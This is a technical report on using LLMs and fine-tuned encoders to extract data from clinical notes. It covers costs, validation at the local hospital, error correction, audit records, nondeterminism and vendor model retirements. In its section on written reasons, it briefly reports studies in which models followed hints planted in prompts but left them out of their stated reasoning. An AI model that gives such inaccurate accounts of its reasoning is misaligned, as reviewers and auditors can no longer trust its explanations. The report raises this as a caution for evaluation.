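A hospital can also reduce token fees by sending the model less text. Schwethelm and colleagues paid €1,894.61 in model fees to build MIMIC-Note-Extract, or about €0.006 per discharge summary. Their software first split each summary into sections. It used rules alone to extract the patient's sex, the hospital service and the discharge destination, and it left three long narrative sections as plain text. For five other sections, it used rules for the simple cases and sent the rest to one of Google's cheaper Gemini models. Only five more sections went to a model every time.

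Those five account for 91% of the fee, and the two medication lists alone for 56%. Rules can save a lot when the wording is uniform. For allergies, they handled 99.1% of the entries and cut the section's cost from an estimated €124.90 to €1.07. They handled only 20% of the entries for major procedures, which doctors describe in more varied ways.

In total, the rules saved €321.24, or 14.5% of what a pipeline without them would have cost. At $60 an hour, that pays for about six hours of work, probably less than it took to write and test the rules. At these prices, the better reason to use rules is that they give the same result every time and anyone can inspect them.

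Schwethelm and colleagues also shortened the output, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $1.50 per million output tokens but $0.25 per million input tokens. They replaced long field names and values with short codes, such as "P" for "PATIENT", and software restored the full words. In a test on 20 samples, this cut output tokens by 9.9% and total cost by 6.0%. Unfamiliar codes may lead a model to choose the wrong value, so a hospital should check accuracy before adopting them for a saving this small.

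Elvas and Carvalho's review describes a related design in which a small model handles the easy cases and a large model rechecks only the difficult ones. This design reduced costs by 80% to 90%, and in one comparison it raised F1 by an average of 2.4%. The hospital still has to annotate notes to train the small model, so the design is most useful when token fees are already high.

### Costs that price lists leave out

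The €1,894.61 model fee does not include staff time. The software that removed patients' identities had deleted words from some section headings, making them unreadable, and the team resolved 5,461 of these cases by hand. Three doctors then checked the extractions in 2,210 reviews covering 13,744 items. Even at half a minute per heading and one minute per review, this adds up to about 82 hours, or $4,900 at $60 an hour. That is more than twice the model fee, and it excludes the time clinicians spent helping to design the output schemas.

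Specialist staff can also cost more than token fees. Suppose an engineer costs a hospital $150,000 a year and spends a quarter of the time maintaining a GPU server and its models. That adds $37,500 a year, the same as the token fees for running Sonnet 5.5 on 4.7 million notes in the worked case. Secure hosting for patient text would add to this. A hospital that already runs such servers may need little extra staff time. A prompted system also needs skilled work, such as the 60 to 80 hours that the esophagitis team spent on its prompts. If the encoder took no comparable development time, 80 hours at $60 an hour would reduce the difference in fixed costs to $7,200 and the break-even volume to 900,000 notes.

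Paying a provider to fine-tune a hosted model would remove the need for a server, but OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing customers pay $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so three passes over 400 notes of 2,400 tokens each would cost $72. They can use the fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires the underlying model, and then they have to train a replacement.

Token fees are the main cost at the largest scale. The $694,000 that SHIELD estimates for Stanford's whole archive would pay for a great deal of annotation and engineering.

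For most hospitals, the largest running cost will be paying people to correct the output. The doctors who checked MIMIC-Note-Extract judged between 92.2% and 99.8% of items correct, depending on the section. The most common errors were omissions (231), followed by wrong details such as a dose or category (157), and only 14 items were invented. Because each summary contains many items, these errors still affect many patients. In the past medical history section, 95.2% of items were correct, but only 72.8% of summaries had no errors. Spending two minutes checking each of the 300,720 summaries would take about 10,000 hours and cost $600,000.

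Differences in accuracy therefore affect the break-even volume far more than token prices do. In the comparison on lung pathology reports, the best zero-shot model returned about 1.5 more false entries per report than the fine-tuned encoder. If a registry worker who already checks every entry needs half a minute to remove a false one, the zero-shot model costs an extra $0.73 per report, and the $12,000 of annotation pays for itself after about 16,500 reports. Up to 36 of the 77 extra entries may have been negative findings that the annotators had skipped, which a reviewer would keep. If all 36 were, the break-even volume rises to about 31,000 reports.

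This calculation leaves out missed facts. The zero-shot model missed more than twice as many as the encoder, so including them would favour the encoder further. The general model has the advantage when it makes fewer errors, as GPT-5.2 did on the multiple sclerosis notes, where the encoder had only 80 training notes. A hospital in that position that chose the encoder would pay both to annotate notes and to correct the encoder's extra mistakes.

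## Testing an extractor at the hospital that will use it

The same model can score very differently at two hospitals. In Martin and colleagues' Calgary chart review, Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the recorded conditions, with a precision of 0.40. On the US notes in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, it found 71%, with about the same precision. Llama 3 70B found 96% in Calgary and 67% in the US notes. The prompts, conditions and reference standards also differed, so the notes may explain only part of the gap. Still, a third hospital could not have predicted its own results from either set of scores.

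In Calgary, Llama 3 70B and Microsoft's Phi-4 would have similar F1 scores, about 0.81 and 0.79, but Llama would add about 41 false conditions for every 100 true ones, and Phi-4 about 24. Results varied considerably by condition.

### Why scores change between hospitals

A fine-tuned extractor learns the writing habits of the doctors whose notes it was trained on. One trained in a heart clinic may read "MS" as mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, even in neurology letters where it means multiple sclerosis. If a note template contains a line the extractor misreads, it repeats the mistake in every note that includes that line. In the seizure study, an encoder trained on epilepsy specialists' notes was 17 points less accurate on other neurologists' notes. Hu and colleagues tested their models on a collection absent from training, and BERT's performance dropped more than that of their largest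 LLaMA-3 model.

Precision also depends on case mix, the share of patients who have each condition. In the US benchmark, annotators marked blood-loss anaemia in 0.6% of the notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 26.5% of those from Boston. An extractor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 90% of the notes with the condition and 5% of the notes without it. If it performed this way at both hospitals, 87% of its flags would be right in Boston but only 10% at the NIH.

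Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, measured the loss at a cancer hospital network in Pakistan, where six clinical experts labelled 200 notes. They fine-tuned four medical encoders on US collections and, separately, on the Pakistani notes, then tested each version on notes from both countries. They also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores:

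| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Problems, tests and treatments | Nine types of drug information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notes | US notes | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| US notes | Pakistani notes | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Pakistani notes | US notes | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| None (GPT-3.5) | US notes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
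| None (GPT-3.5) | Pakistani notes | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning on only 120 to 160 local notes recovered most of the lost accuracy. The exact number is unclear because the paper describes its data split in two different ways. Encoders trained on the Pakistani notes also lost accuracy on the other country's notes, so the difficulty of the Pakistani notes alone doesn't explain the loss. Part of it probably comes from labelling, since annotators in the two countries may have marked concepts differently.

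GPT-3.5 appears to beat the locally tuned encoders on the broad types, but its scores may not be comparable with theirs. Its recall and accuracy are identical to the last decimal in all four of its tests, while the encoders' recall and accuracy differ widely. The two match when software averages recall over all labels in proportion to their frequency, and such an average may include the many easy tokens outside any mention. The study reports accuracy for every model, and on the broad types in the Pakistani notes GPT-3.5 scored lower (0.91) than the locally tuned encoders (0.93 to 0.95).

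A Japanese experiment compared the two approaches on one measure. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, fine-tuned models to find disease names in published case reports, then tested them on progress notes. Ten physicians had each written up the same ten exam-style cases as they would in their own hospitals. These are the exact-match F1 scores:

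| Model | Case reports | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.737 | 0.598 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.784 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot with the annotation guideline | 0.495 | 0.477 |

GPT-4o's score dropped the least on the unfamiliar notes, but it was still 0.12 below BERT's. BERT's main error on the progress notes was false positives, such as labelling platelets and tumour markers as diseases. Both fine-tuned models' scores varied more between clinical cases than between physicians, which suggests that unfamiliar diseases are a bigger problem than unfamiliar writing styles. The physicians wrote these notes for the study, so real notes may be messier.

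### Designing the local test

The intended use determines what counts as an error. The hospital should score an extractor by patient if it feeds a registry, which counts patients, and by note if it triggers drug alerts, since an alert may depend on a single note. It should also set its minimum acceptable recall and precision before seeing any results, because a disappointing score is easy to excuse afterwards.

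The test notes should be a random sample of the notes the extractor will process, drawn from every department that will use it. O'Brien Del Campo, Lituiev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, took one note from each of 250 patients with this blood cancer and split the notes evenly between a development set and a test set. Two abstractors and an adjudicator prepared the reference standard. The team refined the prompts on the development notes until F1 matched the human abstractors' average or stopped improving.

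The best Llama 3 workflow averaged 0.82 over 12 fields. A set of BERT models, fine-tuned on other clinical notes but not specifically on myeloma, averaged 0.65. The team had to drop a thirteenth field, the date of response to first treatment, because it appeared in fewer than 10% of the notes.

Annotators should label the test notes without seeing the extractor's answers. The doctors who checked Schwethelm and colleagues' dataset compared each extraction side by side with the source text, which is quick but makes it easy to accept a plausible wrong answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study from outside medicine, acknowledges the same bias, because its labelling form showed a model's verdict. Existing records are not a safe substitute for fresh labels. A manual review in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*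 found that about 7.5% of the routine reference data were wrong.

Blind annotators also make mistakes, so it helps to re-examine disagreements after scoring. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, calls for two annotators to label at least 200 patients independently. In a subset of 50, reviewers will re-examine every case where the model and both annotators do not all agree, but an error that all three share will remain in the reference standard.

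Failed answers should count as errors. In the US benchmark, Qwen 1 14B gave no usable answer to 65% of the questions. Its F1 was 0.587 when the researchers dropped those questions and 0.054 when they counted them as wrong.

The hospital should report scores for each concept and each patient group. Li and colleagues found that F1 fell steadily with patients' age in all four models. The drop from the youngest group to the oldest was 0.08 for their fine-tuned model and 0.15 for Nemotron, a general model. Older patients had more diagnoses per visit, which may explain the trend. Scores were fairly even across sex, race and language, but some of those groups had fewer than 150 visits.

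Choosing the sample, preparing the reference standard and calculating the scores are the same for both approaches. These steps differ:

| Step | Fine-tuned extractor | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Other notes to label | Training and development notes, from different patients | Development notes |
| What to fix before scoring | Weights, thresholds and post-processing | Prompt, examples, schema, model version, sampling settings and post-processing |
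| Failures to count | Text beyond the input limit | Refusals, cut-off or unreadable answers, and quotations that are not in the note |
| Repeat runs | Usually unnecessary for an encoder with fixed weights | Several, to measure how often answers change |

A change to anything in the second row calls for a new test.

### Leaks that inflate the score

Developers can overfit a prompt to the test notes, just as they can overfit a model's weights. Suppose they try ten prompts on 100 test notes, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the chance errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average. Prompts tested on the same notes tend to share errors, which makes the actual overestimate smaller. If developers revise the prompt after seeing its test score, they have used those notes for development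 and need new ones for the next test.

A general model may also have been trained on the notes in a public benchmark. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that such leakage is widespread and inflates scores. Li and colleagues checked for leakage of MIMIC, the source of many clinical benchmarks. They cut radiology reports off midway through the findings, asked models to continue them, and compared the continuations with the withheld text and with a random report.

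GPT-5.5 reproduced 6.3% of the ten-token sequences in the withheld text, and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 3.2%. Neither reproduced any from the random reports, and Nemotron reproduced none from either source. Standard radiology phrasing could explain the matches, so Li and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out earlier exposure to the text. They doubt that it had much effect, because memorised records should help most with diagnoses that the input never names, and the general models did worst on those.

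Medical encoders can have the same problem. Hasheminasab and colleagues list MIMIC-III among the pretraining sources of both ClinicalBERT and GatorTron, so testing these models on MIMIC-III notes may overstate their accuracy. Testing on a hospital's own unpublished notes avoids most of this risk.

### How many notes the test needs

The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

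where p is the expected score, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a recall of about 0.95 to within 3 points, the test needs 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² = 203 true cases. Schwethelm and colleagues used the same formula with an expected accuracy of 0.80 and a margin of 6 points, which gave 171.

If 2% of notes contain the condition, finding 203 cases takes about 10,150 randomly sampled notes. At 2.5 minutes per note, reviewing them would take one person more than 420 hours. A random sample of 400 notes would contain about eight cases, and if the extractor found seven of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.47 to nearly 1. Precision needs a separate calculation based on the number of flagged notes, and measuring a precision of about 0.90 to within 3 points takes 385 flagged notes.

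Enriched sampling reduces the review work by checking a larger share of the notes that are likely to contain the condition. Suppose 100,000 notes include 2,000 true cases, and the extractor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 3,860 notes, 1,900 of them correctly. Reviewers check 400 flagged notes and 1,000 unflagged ones, and find 197 cases in the first group and one in the second.

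Estimated recall is 0.95 after weighting each sampled note by the number of notes it represents. Each flagged note in the sample represents 3,860 / 400 = 9.65 notes, and each unflagged one represents 96,140 / 1,000 = 96.14. The 197 cases found in the flagged sample therefore represent about 1,901 cases, and the one missed case in the unflagged sample represents about 96. Without the weights, recall would be overstated as 197 / 198, or 99.5%.

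That estimate depends on a single missed case. Estimated recall would have been 0.91 if the reviewers had found two missed cases and 1 if they had found none. Reviewers can improve the estimate by searching the unflagged notes for the condition's names, drugs and tests, then checking a larger share of the matches than of the other notes. If 4,000 notes match and reviewers check 1,000 of them, each missed case they find there represents only four.

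Reviewers still need to check a sample of the other 92,140 notes. Finding no cases in 500 of them would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 550 missed cases. The saving therefore depends on good evidence that the search catches nearly every case.

Checking notes in stages helps a team decide where to look. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a cautious first round of checks to learn about the quality of a hospital's records, followed by a more targeted round. The checks also exposed a fault in the data extraction software, which was written on the assumption that every visit would have vital signs.

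### Correcting counts for extraction errors

In the example above, 1,960 of the 3,860 flagged notes (51%) are false positives. If a study counted every flagged patient as a case, most of its cases would not have the condition, and the condition would appear to affect 3.86% of patients instead of 2%.

Extraction errors also distort comparisons between clinics. If the true rates at two clinics are 2% and 4%, the extractor reports 3.86% and 5.72%, so a twofold difference shrinks to about 1.5-fold. When error rates differ between clinics, equal true rates can also look different. If both clinics have a true rate of 2%, but one uses a template that lowers specificity to 0.96, its reported rate rises from 3.86% to 5.82%.

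The Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper, estimates the true rate from the reported one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding the true and false positives. If θ is the true rate, p the share of notes flagged, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

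In the example, this is (0.0386 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0186 / 0.93 = 0.02, the true rate.

For rare conditions, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity estimate. If the hospital had estimated specificity as 0.97, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, and at 0.99 it would be 3.0%. Checking 500 notes without the condition measures a specificity of 0.98 only to within about 1.2 percentage points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

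The labelled notes used to estimate an extractor's error rates must also resemble the notes in the analysis, so a hospital cannot safely use published sensitivity and specificity. If error rates differ between clinics, each clinic needs its own correction. The correction does not identify which patients are false positives, so a study that must identify individual patients correctly still needs someone to check the flagged notes.

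### Calibration and referral to people

A confidence score that is reliable at one hospital may mislead at another, because the notes and case mix differ. To check calibration locally, staff group the extractions by score and verify a random sample from each group. In this invented example, an extractor returns 10,000 items a month:

| Confidence score | Items per month | Share correct | Reviews per error caught |
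|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 8,000 | 98% | 50 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 88% | 8 |
| Below 0.80 | 500 | 60% | 2.5 |

If people review the lowest group, they catch 200 of the 540 errors in 500 reviews. Adding the middle group catches another 180 but takes 1,500 more reviews. The remaining 160 errors are in the top group, where finding each one would take 50 reviews. Whether the middle group is worth checking depends on the harm an error would cause.

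If a general model doesn't return a confidence score, developers can prompt it for one, measure how often repeated runs agree, or use token probabilities if the provider supplies them. Each method needs the same local check, repeated whenever the prompt changes. When a general model leaves out a concept, no score flags the omission, so reviewers should also check a random sample of notes for which the extractor returned nothing.

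Some items deserve review whatever their score. O'Brien Del Campo and colleagues found that agreement between human abstractors predicted the models' accuracy, so a hospital can send the fields on which people disagree to a reviewer. Contradictory notes are also candidates for review. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test on 40 synthetic letters with deliberate faults, in which ambiguities, contradictions and missing data reduced accuracy but typing errors did not.

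### Using a model to score the answers

Exact matching would treat "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" as different diagnoses, so some researchers have a second model decide whether two answers match. Li and colleagues used a Qwen model for this. Another model counted the same number of matches as Qwen in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review agreed with Qwen in 94 of 100 cases.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the same wording can mislead both models. The judge may also favour answers from a related model, so a judge from a different developer is safer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the objection that using one model to check another is circular, and responds by measuring the judge's errors against human labels. That judge made 8 false-positive and 16 false-negative errors, which partly cancelled out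 in the overall rate. A hospital should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to LLM judges. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones, and 80% of an extractor's answers overall, the corrected accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 82%. People still have to label the sample used to estimate the judge's error rates.

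### Published frameworks

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for reporting medical studies of these models. Researchers who follow it report the model's version and last training date, the dates of the oldest and newest text in the evaluation data, and the data used to develop the prompts. These details help readers judge whether either kind of leak could have inflated the score. The researchers also report how they chose any classification threshold, how many people labelled each note, and how well those people agreed.

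A hospital can use the list to plan its own test, but the list doesn't include a passing score. Researchers often omit items on the list. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the list to studies of kidney medicine and found that details of the data and prompts were often missing.

VALID, a framework for cancer data extracted by models, goes beyond reporting. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, combine three kinds of check:

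1. They compare each variable with the work of expert human abstractors.
2. Software looks for contradictory or implausible values.
3. They repeat an analysis with the extracted data and compare the result with human-abstracted data or an outside source.

*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) applied VALID to 13,901 UK patients with prostate cancer. In a sample of 587 patients, F1 for the date of first diagnosis was within 2.6 points of the human abstractors' score, counting dates up to 30 days apart as matches. In the plausibility checks, as expected, only 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had had their prostate removed, against 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later.

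The repeated analyses gave results similar to those from human-abstracted data. Median survival among patients who had received one class of hormone drug was 44.8 months in the model's data and 42.3 months in the human-abstracted data. The share of patients whose cancer had spread by diagnosis was 18.6% in the model's data and 16.4% in the national registry.

Agreement on median survival is reassuring, but errors can cancel out in a median, so individual variables still need to be compared. The researchers work for Flatiron Health, which developed VALID and supplies the data, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

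Passing such checks once does not show that the extractor will work for patients from a clinic that joins later, so *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data*, an earlier oncology framework, recommends continuous monitoring. When a hospital group adds a clinic, it should label a new sample there before including the clinic's data in its registry.

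## Tracing results and controlling model changes

An auditor may pick one registry entry, such as metformin 500 mg twice a day, and ask where it came from. The hospital can answer only if its software stored the details when it made the entry. For the example note, the record might be:

```
entry:     metformin, present, 500 mg, BID
note:      48213, second version
text:      "Metformin", characters 78 to 86
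model:     gpt-5.2-2025-12-11
prompt:    medications, version 7
settings:  temperature 0, schema version 3
edited by: nobody
time:      2026-03-04 02:17
```

The note's version matters because doctors sometimes amend notes after signing them, and adding a line at the top shifts the character positions of all the text below it. Thousands of entries share the same prompt and schema, so the hospital can store each version of these once and put only the version number in each entry.

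The two approaches supply these details differently:

| Detail | Fine-tuned encoder on the hospital's machines | Hosted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Source text and position | The tagger returns both | Software has to find the model's quotation in the note |
| Model and version | The exact weights file | The dated name that the vendor gives the model |
| Prompt or training set | Training notes and annotation guideline | Instructions, examples and schema |
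| Settings | Thresholds and software versions | Reasoning level, output limit, and temperature if the vendor allows it |
| Human edit and time | The hospital's own log | The hospital's own log |

A prompt is easier to audit than a training set, because anyone can read a page of instructions and check whether it excludes, for example, diabetes that occurs only in pregnancy. An auditor of a fine-tuned encoder can read the annotation guideline and the labelled notes but cannot tell which of them led to a given answer. However, vendors rarely disclose what text they used to train the general model that receives the prompt.

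In the multiple sclerosis study, Hier and colleagues gave a dated version for GPT-5.2, and a download identifier and compression format for the Llama model they ran on their own computer. Their encoder is harder to trace because they trained it five times on different sets of 80 notes. An auditor would also need to know which of the five versions labelled a given note.

### Pointers, scores and written reasons

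A pointer to the text is the quickest explanation to check, because a reviewer can read that passage in the note. Hier and colleagues had GPT-5.2 return an excerpt as evidence for each symptom it reported. When they reviewed the 83 labels that the reference standard lacked, they found no clear hallucinations. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* describes an automatic version of this check, which searches each note for the excerpts a model has quoted.

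A model can quote a note accurately and still assign the wrong label. In 16 of the 83 cases, GPT-5.2 reported a symptom that the note ruled out or described as resolved, for example by citing "No ataxia" as evidence of ataxia. In 12 others, it cited weak evidence, such as a place on a therapist's waiting list as a sign of psychiatric symptoms. A string search would confirm that both quotations appear in the notes, but a person who reads them can reject the labels in seconds.

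Pointers do not help with omissions. Hier and colleagues could not review GPT-5.2's 22 missed labels in the same way because the model had returned no evidence for them. Pointers are also less complete for implied concepts, whose evidence may be in several places. Yang and colleagues therefore score models on how many of the annotators' evidence sentences they retrieve, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

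A confidence score is useful for deciding which entries people should check, provided the hospital has calibrated it on its own notes. It does not show why the extractor gave an answer.

A written reason, such as "the patient takes baclofen, so spasticity is likely", is the easiest kind of explanation to follow but the hardest to verify. The model generates it one token at a time, like its other output, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the answer. If the prompt asks for the label before the reason, the reason cannot have influenced the label. In experiments outside medicine, researchers put a hint in the prompt and found that models followed it but often didn't mention it in their reasons.

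There is little clinical evidence on this point. Hier and colleagues checked whether the evidence supported each label, but this does not establish that the model relied on that evidence. Some correct answers in the CliniCARE-Bench tests came with unsound reports, so a correct answer does not guarantee good reasoning either.

A hospital can test whether a model relied on the passage it cites by deleting that passage and running the note again. Suppose a model reports ataxia and cites "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing". If it still reports ataxia without that passage, it may have found other evidence in the note, or it may be guessing from a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, which often causes ataxia. A reviewer has to read the rest of the note to tell which.

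### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Software divides the token scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token. At 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same note should give the same answer each time, but with hosted models it often doesn't.

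Rounding is part of the cause. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the last digit.

Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order give the same result. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attribute much of it to batching, in which a server processes many customers' requests together. A change in batch size can change the order of the additions, so a model's answer about one patient can depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. The difference is tiny, but when two tokens nearly tie, as "present" and "past" might for an old symptom, it can change which one the model picks, and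 that choice affects every later token.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem for extraction, because free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, while a schema allows fewer ways to express a fact. The same paper cites evidence that models on local machines can repeat their output exactly if the operator fixes the random seed, batch size and decoding settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that special GPU code can make output identical even when batches change, though this has a drawback.

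Confidence scores also vary between runs. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and p is the probability of the first. If rounding shifts the gap between their scores by a small amount δ, the probability changes by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ

A logit shift of δ = 0.04 changes the probability p by about 0.01 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0004 when p is 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this pattern across several models and GPUs, with significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. If a hospital sends every item with a probability below 0.7 to a reviewer, an item close to that threshold may be reviewed on one run and go straight into the database on the next.

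Some vendors have also stopped offering the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request that sets a temperature returns an error under the interface version of 21 October 2026. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Hospitals that use these models have to measure repeatability, for example by running the same notes twice and counting the fields that change. Even if 200 notes give identical results, the true share of notes that change could be as high as about 1.5%.

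### How much the prompt's wording matters

Hier and colleagues tested how sensitive GPT-5.2 was to its prompt by rerunning 10 of their 100 notes with longer and shorter definitions, longer and shorter rules, and three temperatures. The macro-average F1 stayed between 0.590 and 0.638. The model scored 0.633 with short definitions and 0.601 with long ones. Temperature 0 gave the lowest score and 0.5 the highest, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation. They concluded that the results did not depend strongly on one wording, but cautioned that the test was small.

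Ten notes are too few to settle the question. With 17 symptom categories, the macro-average rises by 0.059 if one category's F1 goes from 0 to 1, which is more than the whole range observed. Some symptoms are so rare that 10 notes probably contain no cases. Neither annotator found hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes), for instance, in more than five of the 100 notes. The average can also stay stable while the labels of individual patients change.

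Other studies found that the choice of prompt had much larger effects, changing GPT-5's F1 on MedicalBench by more than 0.2 and Llama 2's accuracy in the seizure study by 24 points. Those prompts differed in what they asked for or what context they supplied, whereas Hier and colleagues kept the same task and mostly varied the length of the text. A hospital can therefore expect rephrasing to matter less than adding or removing a rule, but it should still give every edited prompt a new version number and retest it.

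Reviewing errors can show which rule to add. Hier and colleagues suggest telling the model not to infer symptoms from drugs alone. That would address 4 of the 38 false positives they did not judge probably valid, while a clearer rule on negated and resolved symptoms would address 16.

### Who can change the model

A fine-tuned extractor on the hospital's own machines changes only when the hospital changes it, but the notes keep changing. An encoder trained on notes from 2018 had no examples of COVID-19, and a new note template can introduce a layout the encoder has never processed. Its accuracy then falls without any change in the software, and staff won't notice unless they keep checking samples. The hospital also needs someone who can retrain the model, and it may lose that knowledge if one engineer leaves.

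With a hosted model, the vendor decides. The main vendors publish these terms:

| Vendor | Minimum notice of retirement | At retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants | Requests fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
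| Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Foundry service | 60 days, with a normal life of 18 months | Standard deployments switch to a newer model unless the customer opts out | Two GPT-4o versions became GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |

The notice can be shorter in practice. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten it for safety or compliance reasons, and it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock have to check Amazon's dates, because Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates.

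Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months. If every model lasted that long, a cancer registry that runs for 20 years would have to change models about 17 times. Researchers have the same problem, since they will not be able to repeat the MedicalBench tests of GPT-5 and o3 through OpenAI's standard service after 11 December 2026.

Automatically switching models can be worse than a failed request, because the extractor keeps working and nothing prompts anyone to check it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that had specified 3.7 Flash would have received answers from another model. Google says that on its separate cloud service, requests for a retired model typically return an error instead.

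Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

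The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Few hospitals can have depended on the models, because Anthropic had released them only three days before the order. Its other models stayed available. But the published notice periods did not protect customers, and a similar order could affect a model that hospitals have used for a year.

Fable 5 also returned with a new safety filter. When the filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The filter targets cybersecurity, so clinical notes should rarely trigger it, but the audit record should still name both the model the hospital requested and the one that answered.

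### Preparing for a change

Vendors often offer an alias, a general name that always leads to a recent model. For example, OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new version on 7 October 2026. A hospital should instead request a dated or numbered version, a practice called pinning. Pinning prevents silent upgrades through an alias, but not a model's retirement or a switch like Google's. On Microsoft's service, the customer can also turn off automatic upgrades, so the extractor stops working when its model is retired instead of switching to another one.

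To detect the remaining changes, the hospital needs to run a regression test before every planned change and at regular intervals, using a fixed set of notes with verified answers. The test should compare individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the old model gets 930 of 1,000 fields right and the new one gets 935. The new model may have corrected 40 errors and made 35 new ones, in which case the difference of five fields could easily be due to chance. If the 35 new errors are all in drug doses, the hospital should keep the old model while it revises the prompt.

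The hospital should store the test and prompts itself. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted prompts and evaluation tools, so customers who kept prompts or tests there had to move them.

A fixed test set gradually stops resembling current notes, so the hospital should also run the old and new models side by side on live notes. At 5,000 notes a week and $0.008 per note, four weeks of this adds $160 in fees. If the models disagree on 5% of the 20,000 notes and a reviewer spends two minutes on each disagreement, the review takes about 33 hours. Four weeks fits within a 60-day notice period only if the hospital starts promptly. The reviewer should also check some of the matching answers, as with the paired models at Great Ormond Street.

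If a model is withdrawn suddenly, the hospital has no time for a parallel run, so it needs a fallback model that it has already tested, with a prompt adjusted to suit it. Another Claude model would have been enough in June 2026, but a fallback from a different company, or one on the hospital's own machines, would also work if the hospital lost access to all of a vendor's models. A registry may not need a fallback, since it can store new notes for three weeks and process them later, but drug alerts cannot be delayed.

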